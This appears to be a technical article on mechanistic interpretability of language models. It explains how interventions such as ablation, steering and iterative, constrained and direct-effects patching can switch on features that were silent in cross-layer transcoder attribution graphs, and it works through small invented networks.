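# Iterative Patching and Features That Appear Only When a Circuit Is Intervened On

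## Features, circuits and baseline activity

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of internal components and the connections among them that account for a particular behaviour. A circuit based only on observation is a hypothesis, so researchers test it by intervening. They change a component while the network runs and check whether the other components and the output change as expected if the hypothesis is correct.

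Intervening on a circuit can activate components that were inactive when the network ran undisturbed. The measured effect then combines the effect of the mechanism under study with a response to the intervention. Iterative patching lets these newly active components appear and have their own effects, while other procedures block them. Judging what such a component means for a circuit requires some knowledge of what the components are, how researchers assemble them into a circuit, and why the circuit excludes inactive ones.

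### From neurons to sparse features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a vector for each token, the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an attention pattern fixes how much comes from where. The MLP works within a single position and passes the vector through a bank of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. Both parts add their output to the stream. Leaving out the token indices, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

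$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{pre}), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

where h runs over the attention heads, the separate attention units of a layer. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

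Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, which makes them less suitable as circuit components than they first appear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is hard in practice to decide when a neuron is actively firing, because neurons are often non-zero.

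A sparse dictionary avoids both problems. It is an auxiliary network that represents the model's activity with a much larger set of units, called features, often 32 for each input dimension. A training penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which the dictionary scales by that activation and adds to its output. Many features have a describable meaning. For instance, Dunefsky and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small whose strongest direct inputs were tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it appears to activate on European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

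The earliest dictionaries of this kind, sparse autoencoders, reconstruct their input activations. This makes circuits hard to study, because a researcher who wants to learn how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it still has to go through a very large number of neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it replaces the MLP's computation. Its features seem to be no harder to interpret. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

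Features and neurons may differ less than this history suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and counts such features in the circuits of nine open-source transcoders. This weakens the claim that a dictionary always uncovers new units, but a feature is still either active or exactly zero, which is the property that matters most here.

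### The threshold

The circuits at issue come mostly from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at the AI company Anthropic. A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

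$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

and the CLT rebuilds the MLP output of layer $\ell$ by summing the contributions of features at that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The quantity inside the brackets of the first equation is the pre-activation $z$, the summed input to each feature. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines JumpReLU as $z \cdot H(z - \theta)$, where $\theta$ is a threshold and $H$ is a step function equal to one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. If the threshold is 0.5, an input of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.6 and an input of 0.4 gives zero.

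The simpler ReLU cuts off at zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a feature's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the thing it represents is absent, so ReLU lets through false positives. Lowering every pre-activation by a constant removes them, but it also makes the feature's activation too weak when the thing is present. A separate threshold removes the false positives without weakening the activations above it.

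Training determines the threshold. The loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use for their autoencoders adds a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, for each active feature. The best threshold, by their derivation, is the point where activating the feature improves the reconstruction by about $\lambda$. So a silent feature, one whose activation is zero at baseline (the run with no intervention), may still have received positive input that was below the threshold.

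Only about one feature in a hundred thousand is active on a given token in the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The one for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. These counts are partly a design choice, since the team aimed for the low hundreds after seeing which settings gave readable circuits. A different sparsity penalty would have changed how many features were active.

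### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts where the research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and their best replacement model chose the same token half the time. Small reconstruction errors at one layer disturb the input to the next and compound across layers.

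To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps (which rescale the stream) at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The resulting model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only on that prompt, because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the error terms are specific to the input. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Even on the original prompt, the two models may reach the same outputs by different mechanisms.

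With attention and normalisation frozen, the feature thresholds are the only nonlinearity left. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the construction to an image-generating model, states that interactions between features are linear "under the assumption of a fixed active set", meaning that no feature switches on or off. An intervention that pushes a feature across its threshold breaks this assumption.

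### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features (each at a given layer and token position), the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest outputs. Its edges are direct linear effects. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

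where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much the target's pre-activation rises per unit of that activation. In the simplest case, two transcoder features at the same token position, $w$ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. In general it sums over every linear route between them, including routes through the frozen attention heads. For embeddings and error terms, which have no activation to multiply by, the edge is the direct effect itself.

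Because everything between thresholds is linear, a target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which, together with features for naming a capital, promote a group of features that favour the output "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to one of the Austin features, a capital feature contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.3. The Austin feature's pre-activation is then (4 × 0.5) + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, which is also its activation if its threshold is lower than that.

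Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten. Published circuits are usually smaller still, with similar features grouped by hand into a dozen or so boxes.

These graphs have two well-known gaps. The first is that error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. The replacement score measures the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that avoids error nodes entirely. The best of the four architectures compared in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617, so nearly two fifths of the influence passed through at least one error node. The second gap is that the basic graph takes attention patterns as given, although *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature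 Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain them.

A third gap arises because, by default, the graph includes only active features as nodes. Hanna and colleagues' open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, likewise computes the direct effects of each "non-zero" feature. A silent feature has no direct effect as a source, because $a_s = 0$ makes every outgoing edge zero. As a target, however, it may receive positive and negative inputs from active features, with a total below its threshold. The graph omits this total, so it does not distinguish a feature that narrowly missed its threshold from one that received no input or one that other features actively suppressed.

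Leaving out inactive features makes the method workable, since nobody can inspect 30 million nodes, but it also means that an attribution graph describes only the baseline run. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes only active features take part in the mechanism, and that the assumption can fail.

### Kinds of intervention

Researchers test whether the original model works as the graph suggests by changing something in that model. The oldest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on another input.

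*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation to zero ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value for most components and can take the model far from its usual range of activity. Mean and resample ablation also remove less, because they delete the information that varies across the dataset and leave whatever is constant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of two prompts that differ only in naming Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Swapping activations between them finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that represent that the answer should be a country. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, which may never occur on any real input, while resample ablation inserts values that did occur and averages their effects.

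The objection to using zero as a baseline is weaker for sparse features, because they are already zero on nearly every token. However, setting one feature to zero while the features that usually activate with it stay active can still produce a combination that rarely occurs in normal runs of the model.

Researchers who work with features more often use steering, which means multiplying an activation by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a factor of −1 reverses the contribution. Ameisen and colleagues often found that zero was too weak to change the output and used negative factors, in one case −5. They suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but such a large change also moves the model further from anything it does at baseline.

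The remaining kind of intervention is patching, in which the researcher inserts a value from another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues ran a matching prompt about Oakland, identified its California features, and activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues reproduced the result in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.30.

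In that experiment, the researchers chose the California features and switched them on. An intervention can also activate features that nobody set, by changing their inputs enough to raise their pre-activations above the threshold. These are recruited features. They were inactive at baseline, so the baseline graph has no node for them, and whether they appear after an intervention depends on the patching procedure. They might belong to the mechanism that produced the original answer, to a backup that the model uses only when something fails, or to no mechanism that operates on ordinary inputs. It is therefore unclear what their appearance shows about the circuit.

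## How an intervention switches on a silent feature

An intervention switches on a silent feature if it raises the feature's pre-activation by more than the baseline gap between that pre-activation and the feature's threshold. Both the increase and the gap come from the same linear sums that underlie an attribution graph.

### The threshold-crossing condition

A feature $t$ is silent when its inputs add up to a pre-activation $h_t$ below its threshold $\theta_t$. Its shortfall is the difference, $\theta_t - h_t$.

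A researcher now changes the activation of an earlier feature $s$ by $\Delta a_s$. In the local replacement model the embeddings and error terms stay constant, so the new pre-activation is

$$h_t' = h_t + w_{s \to t}\,\Delta a_s + \sum_{u} w_{u \to t}\,\Delta a_u$$

where $u$ runs over every other feature whose activation changed because of the intervention. Feature $t$ turns on when the added terms exceed its shortfall:

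$$w_{s \to t}\,\Delta a_s + \sum_{u} w_{u \to t}\,\Delta a_u > \theta_t - h_t$$

Steering $s$ by a factor $m$ changes its activation by $(m-1)\,a_s$, so its direct contribution to $t$ changes by $(m-1)\,A_{s \to t}$, where $A_{s \to t}$ is the weight the edge would have if $t$ had a node in the graph. Ablation is the case $m = 0$, which subtracts the edge weight. If nothing else changes, ablating $s$ activates $t$ only when the edge is negative (so $s$ inhibits $t$) and larger in size than the shortfall. With a shortfall of 1 and an edge of −0.6, ablation adds 0.6 and $t$ stays silent, while steering by a factor of −1 adds 1.2 and turns it on. Ameisen and colleagues propose looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. For direct effects, these are the inactive features with a negative incoming edge larger in size than their shortfall.

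The condition is exact only in the local replacement model. In the original model, an intervention also changes the activity of the MLP neurons and the part of their output that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. When Ameisen and colleagues applied matching perturbations to both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The condition therefore predicts fairly well which features will switch on just after an intervention, but much less well many layers later.

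### A network of three units

An invented network shows what recruitment does to a measurement. Its units use ReLU with a threshold of zero:

$$A = 4, \quad B = \text{ReLU}(0.5A) = 2, \quad C = \text{ReLU}(3 - A) = 0$$

$$\text{logit} = 0.5A + B + C = 4$$

The constant 3 in $C$ stands for everything else that excites it. At baseline, inhibition from $A$ outweighs that input, so $C$ has a pre-activation of −1 and is silent. A graph of this run would contain $A$ and $B$ but not $C$. It would show $A$ contributing 2 to the logit directly and 2 through $B$, implying that ablating $A$ would lower the logit by 4, to 0.

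Ablating $A$ leaves $C$ with an input of 3 and no opposing input, so $C$ rises to 3. The logit is then 3, a fall of only 1. A researcher who saw only the logit might conclude that $A$ matters little, although at baseline the whole logit depended on it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a related bias, in which tests of this kind can miss a cause entirely when several causes are each sufficient for the same effect.

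Ameisen and colleagues recognise that initially inactive components could dampen a perturbation in this way. To estimate how often graph predictions fail, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how downstream features changed. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This result is encouraging for the graphs but is little evidence about recruitment, because the test divides each target feature's change by its original activation. That is impossible for a feature that started at zero, so the test could detect a recruited feature only through its effects on features that were already active.

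Varying $A$ gives the dose curve, which is the logit at each intervention strength. The last column omits $C$ to show what the units active at baseline would produce by themselves.

| Steering factor | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Logit | Logit without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 (baseline) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
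| −1 | −4 | 0 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

As $A$ falls from 4 to 3, the logit also falls from 4 to 3. It then stays at 3 until $A = 0$, because the increase through $C$ cancels the combined decrease from $A$ and $B$. Below zero, $B$ is silent, so its contribution can't fall any further. Each further unit decrease in $A$ lowers the logit by half a unit through the direct path and raises it by one unit through $C$, so the logit rises to 5 at $A = -4$.

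The kink at $A = 3$ is where $C$ reaches its threshold. $A$ and $B$ are active on both sides of it, and $C$ is active only below it. In general, a ReLU network is a single linear function as long as the same units stay active. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes this pattern by classing each neuron as ON or OFF according to the sign of its pre-activation. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls the set of inputs that share a pattern the function's "region of validity". A point on the boundary fits more than one pattern, as *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) points out, which is why the formulas for both sides give a logit of 3 at $A = 3$. These papers deal with changes to a network's input, but the same arithmetic applies to changes to a unit inside it. An attribution graph describes only the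 linear function for the baseline pattern.

With JumpReLU, the curve can jump as well as bend. If $C$ had a threshold of 0.5, it would stay silent until $A$ fell to 2.5, and the logit would fall to 2.5 too. Once $A$ fell just below 2.5, $C$ would switch on at 0.5 and the logit would jump to 3. A tiny change in the strength of an intervention can therefore noticeably change the result.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also warns that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, and the flat stretch is an example. If the baseline had been $A = 3$, $B$ would depend on $A$ and the logit would depend on $B$, yet ablating $A$ would leave the logit at exactly 3. Confirming each link of a circuit separately therefore does not guarantee that the last component depends on the first.

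Steering by −1 causes a worse problem than ablation because it reverses the sign of the effect. Ablation lowers the logit by 1, which is at least the direction the graph predicts. Steering by −1 sets $A$ to −4 and raises the logit by 1, so a researcher who tried only that factor would conclude that $A$ opposes the answer it supports. Lindsey and colleagues warn that mechanisms missing from a graph may overwhelm the direct effects it predicts, and $C$ is such a mechanism. Doubling $A$ gives exactly the logit the graph predicts, because it pushes $C$ further below its threshold.

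### Routes to the threshold

Under ablation, $C$ turns on through release from inhibition, meaning that the intervention removes something that was active at baseline and inhibiting $C$. $C$ turns on only if its remaining inputs are enough to push it over the threshold, so release depends on excitation already present on the original prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features that known-entity features suppress are likely candidates for this kind of release.

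Direct excitation instead supplies input that was missing at baseline. A researcher can amplify or inject a feature that has a positive weight to the silent one. If the weight is negative, pushing the feature's activation below zero also works, because the product of two negatives is a positive input. No prompt could produce that input through the same feature, since activations are never negative in an unmodified run. At $A = -4$, the activation of $C$ is 7, of which 3 comes from release and 4 from the negative value of $A$. A unit defined as $\text{ReLU}(-1 - A)$ would have no other positive input, so it would stay silent when $A$ was ablated and switch on only once $A$ fell below −1.

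An addition experiment may show an intervention switching on silent features. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues steered the features for a number ending in 6 by −1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. A confident wrong answer presumably needs positive support, not just weaker support for the right one. Features that favour a final 8 have no obvious reason to be active on this sum, so the intervention plausibly switched them on, though this is not established. The team caution against reading much into the particular digit, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same logic would predict 92.

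Patching in values from another prompt can still excite a feature directly, even though those values occurred naturally. Ameisen and colleagues explain that models need intermediate features for addition because a feature that sums its inputs linearly and activates for 1+4 and 2+3 must also activate for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. The same linearity allows a feature to be silent on two prompts and active on a mixture of them. Suppose two groups of inputs contribute +2 and −3 to a feature on one prompt, and −4 and +3 on another. Both totals are −1, so the feature is silent on both prompts. Patching the second group's value from the second prompt into the first gives 2 + 3 = 5, and the feature switches on.

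It is hard to predict how far such effects will spread. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering a feature is "rarely clean" and tries to predict the side effects from easily computed statistics of the feature. One of its measures, collateral spread, is how broadly and how much other features change. The statistic that predicted side effects best differed from model to model, so there is no general rule yet. A May 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, ranks a feature's downstream targets by their connection weights, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. The ranking modestly improved a language model's ability to identify which feature would have a steering effect. But it is poorly suited to finding recruited features. If one feature nearly always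 keeps another silent, the two are rarely active together, so the adjustment shrinks the connection between them. Dropping the adjustment doesn't solve this, because the raw weights include interference weights between features that never activate together on ordinary text.

A recruited feature can recruit others, which is how features with no direct connection to the intervention become active. Suppose the invented network has a later unit, $D = \text{ReLU}(C - 2)$, that has no effect on the logit. $A$ has no edge to $D$, so the direct term in the threshold condition is zero at any dose. But once $A$ falls below 1, $C$ exceeds 2 and $D$ switches on, reaching 1 under full ablation. Anyone who checked only the direct edges from $A$ would miss $D$. To find it, they would have to calculate the change in $C$ and then the effect of that change on later units.

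All of this assumes frozen attention patterns. If the patterns can change, an intervention may also change which token positions a head reads from, and so give a silent feature information that it did not receive at baseline. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that appear to mark the correct option and are crucial to the answer. They suspect that attention uses this marking to find the right letter. If so, suppressing the three features could shift attention to a wrong option and switch on features for that option's letter. The team held attention patterns at their baseline values during its interventions, so this could not happen in those experiments.

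How much the attention route matters probably varies with the behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied refusal, which researchers can steer by adding a vector to the residual stream. Freezing all attention scores during steering reduced steering performance by only about 8.75% across two model families, so most of the effect evidently did not require attention scores to change. A behaviour that relies on looking up the right token could depend on those changes much more.

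An intervention can also switch on a silent feature by changing the normalisation, though this is less obvious. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* read the MLP's input after normalisation, so their pre-activations depend on the overall size of the stream as well as its contents. Suppose an intervention removes a large component that has no connection to feature $t$, and the normalisation denominator shrinks by a fifth. Ignoring any constant term, every remaining input to $t$ then grows by a quarter. A pre-activation of 0.45 becomes about 0.56, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Rescaling cannot make a negative total positive, so this can only switch on features whose input was already positive but below their threshold. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators cause their local replacement model to mispredict the size of perturbation effects much more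 than their direction. If they are right, normalisation considerably affects how strongly the original model responds.

### Why researchers steer past zero

Researchers steer by −1 or −5, even though ablation can already recruit features, because weaker interventions often leave the output almost unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues studied how their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Steering the feature group that promotes an A in the second position had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a visible one at −5. They attribute this partly to the group's size, since it contained one feature and the corresponding group for D contained six. The A feature's influence on the logit was also indirect, passing through another group.

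A single feature usually captures only part of a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. What seems to be one step, preparing to say "during", is therefore spread over many narrower features. The dictionary also misses some of the model's activity. The largest dictionary for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Setting a chosen feature to zero leaves its near-duplicates and the unreconstructed remainder in place, and they may still carry much the same information. Setting it to a negative value subtracts more than the feature originally supplied, which can offset some of what the others still contribute.

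Injected features need extra strength as well. Ameisen and colleagues often set them to values well above their typical activations. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with features for places that are not US states, they needed larger injections than for other states. They suggest these features "fit" the circuit on that prompt less naturally.

Larger negative factors should also recruit more features, although this is inferred from the threshold condition, not measured. Ablation recruits a feature by the direct route only if its inhibitory edge is larger than its shortfall. At a factor of −1 the edge only has to exceed half the shortfall, and at −5 a sixth. Any feature that ablation would recruit directly therefore also meets the condition at −5, as do others with much weaker connections to the source. The number of recruited features may not necessarily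 grow steadily with the factor, since some will inhibit others. Features that are already active also grow stronger. At a factor of −5 in the three-unit network, $C$ reaches 23 and the logit reaches 13, more than three times its baseline value, even though the researcher was trying to suppress a unit that supports the logit.

Behaviour under strong steering is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example on a scale where 0 means no steering. The unsteered model used both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5 it began to discuss gender dynamics in nursing, and at 12 it discussed gender representation in education. Anthropic warns that high factors may compromise the quality and relevance of responses. Recruited features could explain this shift, but so could the steered feature's direct effect on the output once that effect is large enough. We cannot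 distinguish these explanations from the outputs alone.

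## Three ways to patch a feature: iterative, constrained and direct-effects patching

The patching procedure determines whether a silent feature can affect the output once an intervention has pushed it over its threshold. Iterative patching allows this effect, constrained patching blocks it in a chosen range of layers, and direct-effects patching blocks it in every layer. Researchers need special procedures because cross-layer features are awkward to intervene on.

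### Double counting

A per-layer transcoder's features write only to the MLP output of their own layer, so a researcher can change a feature's activation and adjust what it writes there. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding the change to the stream at each of them while the model runs risks counting the feature's effect twice. Their example is a feature in layer 1 that writes to layers 2, 3 and onward. In the original model, the activity it describes in layer 2 may cause the activity it describes in layer 3. If so, changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, and the researcher's change at layer 3 is added to that.

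An invented example shows how quickly the error grows. Suppose layer 2 writes 1 unit in some direction, and the MLPs in layers 3 and 4 each copy whatever the previous layer wrote. The total is 3, and a cross-layer transcoder can describe all of it as one feature that writes 1 unit to each layer. Removing the feature should therefore bring the total to 0. If a researcher subtracts 1 at each layer as the model runs, layer 2's output becomes 0. Layer 3 copies that 0, and the subtraction brings it to −1. Layer 4 copies the −1, and the subtraction brings it to −2. The total is −3, a drop of 6 instead of 3.

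Intervening at a single layer would avoid the problem but would test only part of an edge in an attribution graph, because an edge sums a feature's writes over several layers. Researchers also often change a group of features at once, and those features may write to different layers.

### Constrained patching

Constrained patching avoids double counting by fixing the MLP outputs instead of adding to them. The researcher first chooses the patching range, which is the set of consecutive layers where the intervention applies, and then takes these steps:

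1. Run the model on the unmodified prompt and store the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the activation $a_s$ of the chosen feature.
2. Pick a new activation $a_s'$ and calculate what each MLP output in the range would be if this feature's contribution were the only thing that changed.
3. Clamp the MLP outputs in the range to these precomputed values, even though the altered stream would have led the MLPs to produce something else.
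4. Resume the normal forward pass after the last layer in the range, so that later MLPs compute their outputs afresh. Keep the attention patterns at their stored values.
5. Read the logits, and encode the stream to see how other features changed.

If $y^{\ell}$ is the baseline MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer, the clamped value is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a_s' - a_s)\, d_s^{\ell}$$

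In the copying example, this sets all three layers to 0 and the total falls by 3, as it should.

Constrained patching doesn't prevent recruitment. After the patched range of layers, the model's own MLPs run normally on the altered residual stream, so inactive features there can become active and influence the output.

Inside the intervention range, a feature's measured activation can differ from its actual contribution. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a source feature in layer 1 and an intervention that covers layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 receives the altered stream, so its measured activation can change and may even cross its threshold. But the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 stay at their precomputed values, which overwrites some or all of the knock-on effects. The response of layer 3's own MLP is lost for the same reason. Some features that become active after a constrained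 intervention may therefore have little or no influence on the reported logit.

If the range ends too early, the intervention changes only a fraction of what the feature writes. If it covers every layer, it fixes all the MLP outputs, so the experiment can't show how the model responds. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off makes a feature's entire effect hard to measure.

They illustrate the trade-off with the acronym prompt that their research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Analytics" support that answer mostly through intermediate groups of features in layer 13 and beyond, which promote an A in the second position, then "DA", then "DAG". The team steered each Analytics feature by a large factor over a range of layers that always started at layer 1, and varied the end layer.

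Based on the graph, the effect on the "DAG" logit should plateau before layer 13, since by then the intervention has changed most of what the intermediate groups receive from the Analytics features. Once the range extends into the layers that contain those groups, the intervention starts to fix their contributions at baseline, so they keep promoting "DAG" and the measured effect shrinks. Once the range reaches the final layer, only the direct effect of the Analytics features on the logit is left. The decline would therefore come from the procedure and would not mean that the later layers matter less.

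For their main acronym experiments, the team chose the end layer that suppressed the logit most for each group of features. This is a sensible way to avoid missing an effect, but it selects the largest of several measurements. They acknowledge that their validation is coarse, partly because of this choice, and that the graphs make much finer predictions than these interventions can test.

### Iterative patching

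Iterative patching keeps the idea of a range but lets the features inside it respond:

1. Run the model on the unmodified prompt and store the feature activations, along with the attention patterns if these are to stay fixed.
2. Set the chosen feature to its new value and rebuild the MLP output of the first layer in the range accordingly.
3. Pass the altered stream to the next layer and encode it again. Accept whatever activations result, including those of features that were silent at baseline.
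4. Decode the features that write to this layer, which gives its new MLP output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the end of the range.
6. Insert the resulting stream into the original model and let its remaining layers run normally.

This doesn't count anything twice, because the dictionary's features replace the model's MLPs throughout the range. In Ameisen and colleagues' illustration, changing one feature in layer 1 alters two features in layer 2, which then affect features in later layers. Any affected feature can go up, go down, switch off or switch on.

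One of the team's two reasons for not using this procedure to validate graphs is that each layer requires another round of encoding and decoding, so reconstruction errors build up within the range. An error in the right direction can activate a silent feature near its threshold just as a real signal would, so some recruited features may have no counterpart in the original model.

Their other reason is that the perturbation is less precise. Validation is usually meant to check a specific edge or chain of edges. If dozens of features change within the range, a drop in the logit could have come through any of them, so the result is weak evidence about that chain.

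Still, iterative patching is the only one of these procedures in which a feature inside the range can switch on and have effects there. Measuring the full effect of changing a feature requires including those effects. Ameisen and colleagues grant that iterative patching captures all of them, "at least according to the replacement model". The qualification matters because the dictionary, rather than the original model, generates the response that iterative patching describes feature by feature. When a constrained range ends early, the original model's MLPs produce most of the response, so the response is real but not yet described in terms of features.

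### Direct-effects patching

Direct-effects patching removes every response:

1. Run the model on the unmodified prompt and store the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs at every layer.
2. Change the chosen feature and calculate the resulting change in its writes to every layer.
3. Keep all the stored quantities fixed through the last layer, so that the only things that move are the feature's own writes, carried by the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
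4. Read the change in the logits or in another feature's pre-activation.

The forward pass never resumes normally. A silent feature's pre-activation may rise above its threshold, but the feature can't affect later layers.

When direct-effects patching steers a feature by a factor $m$, the logit changes by $(m-1)$ times the edge from the feature to the logit, which is already in the attribution graph. Hanna and colleagues note that one backward pass from a target gives all such direct effects on it. Direct-effects patching can catch a mistake in the code that computes the edges, but it can't show whether the model uses the mechanism in the graph. Its result is more useful as a reference value, because subtracting it from the effect of a less restricted intervention leaves the part that depended on other components responding.

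Constrained patching over a range that covers the whole model is nearly equivalent to this, since it also fixes every MLP output. The results differ only if the normalisation denominators are free to change.

### The procedures on one network

In the three-unit network, the effect of ablating $A$ depends on the patching procedure. $A$ is in layer 1, and $B$ and $C$ are in layer 2. At baseline, $A$ is 4, $B$ is 2, $C$ is inactive and the logit is 4. The table shows the results of ablating $A$. For $B$ and $C$, it lists the values that contribute to the logit.

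| Procedure | $B$ | $C$ | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the active paths | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Iterative, layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Constrained, range ends at layer 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Constrained, range ends at layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Direct effects only | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Iterative patching and the short constrained range agree because both let layer 2 respond to the loss of $A$. In a real model they could differ, since iterative patching would compute layer 2 with the dictionary and constrained patching would use the original MLP. Extending the constrained range to layer 2 keeps $C$ from contributing, but it also holds $B$ at its baseline value, even though $B$ is a legitimate intermediate step that normally depends on $A$.

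None of the procedures gives the 0 that the active paths predict. Clamping applies to whole layers, so it can't block a recruited feature without also blocking the active features in the same layer. Getting 0 would require keeping only $C$ inactive while letting $B$ respond.

In this network, a feature's encoded activation can also differ from the value that contributes to the logit. In the constrained run that ends at layer 2, the altered stream reaches both units, so encoding it gives $B = 0$ and $C = 3$. But the logit depends on the clamped values, $B = 2$ and $C = 0$. Someone who plotted the activations next to the logit would see $C$ switch on and might wrongly conclude that it affected the logit in that run.

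In the acronym example, extending the range should make the intervention look weaker, because it blocks the response of the groups between "Analytics" and the logit, which support the answer. In this network, extending the range to layer 2 makes the intervention look stronger, −2 instead of −1, because the response it blocks works against the intervention overall. A rule that picks the end layer with the greatest suppression would therefore choose layer 2 and hide $C$'s compensation. The acronym experiments followed such a rule. There is no evidence that it hid anything there, but it does favour ranges that block compensating features.

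### Direct, indirect and total effects

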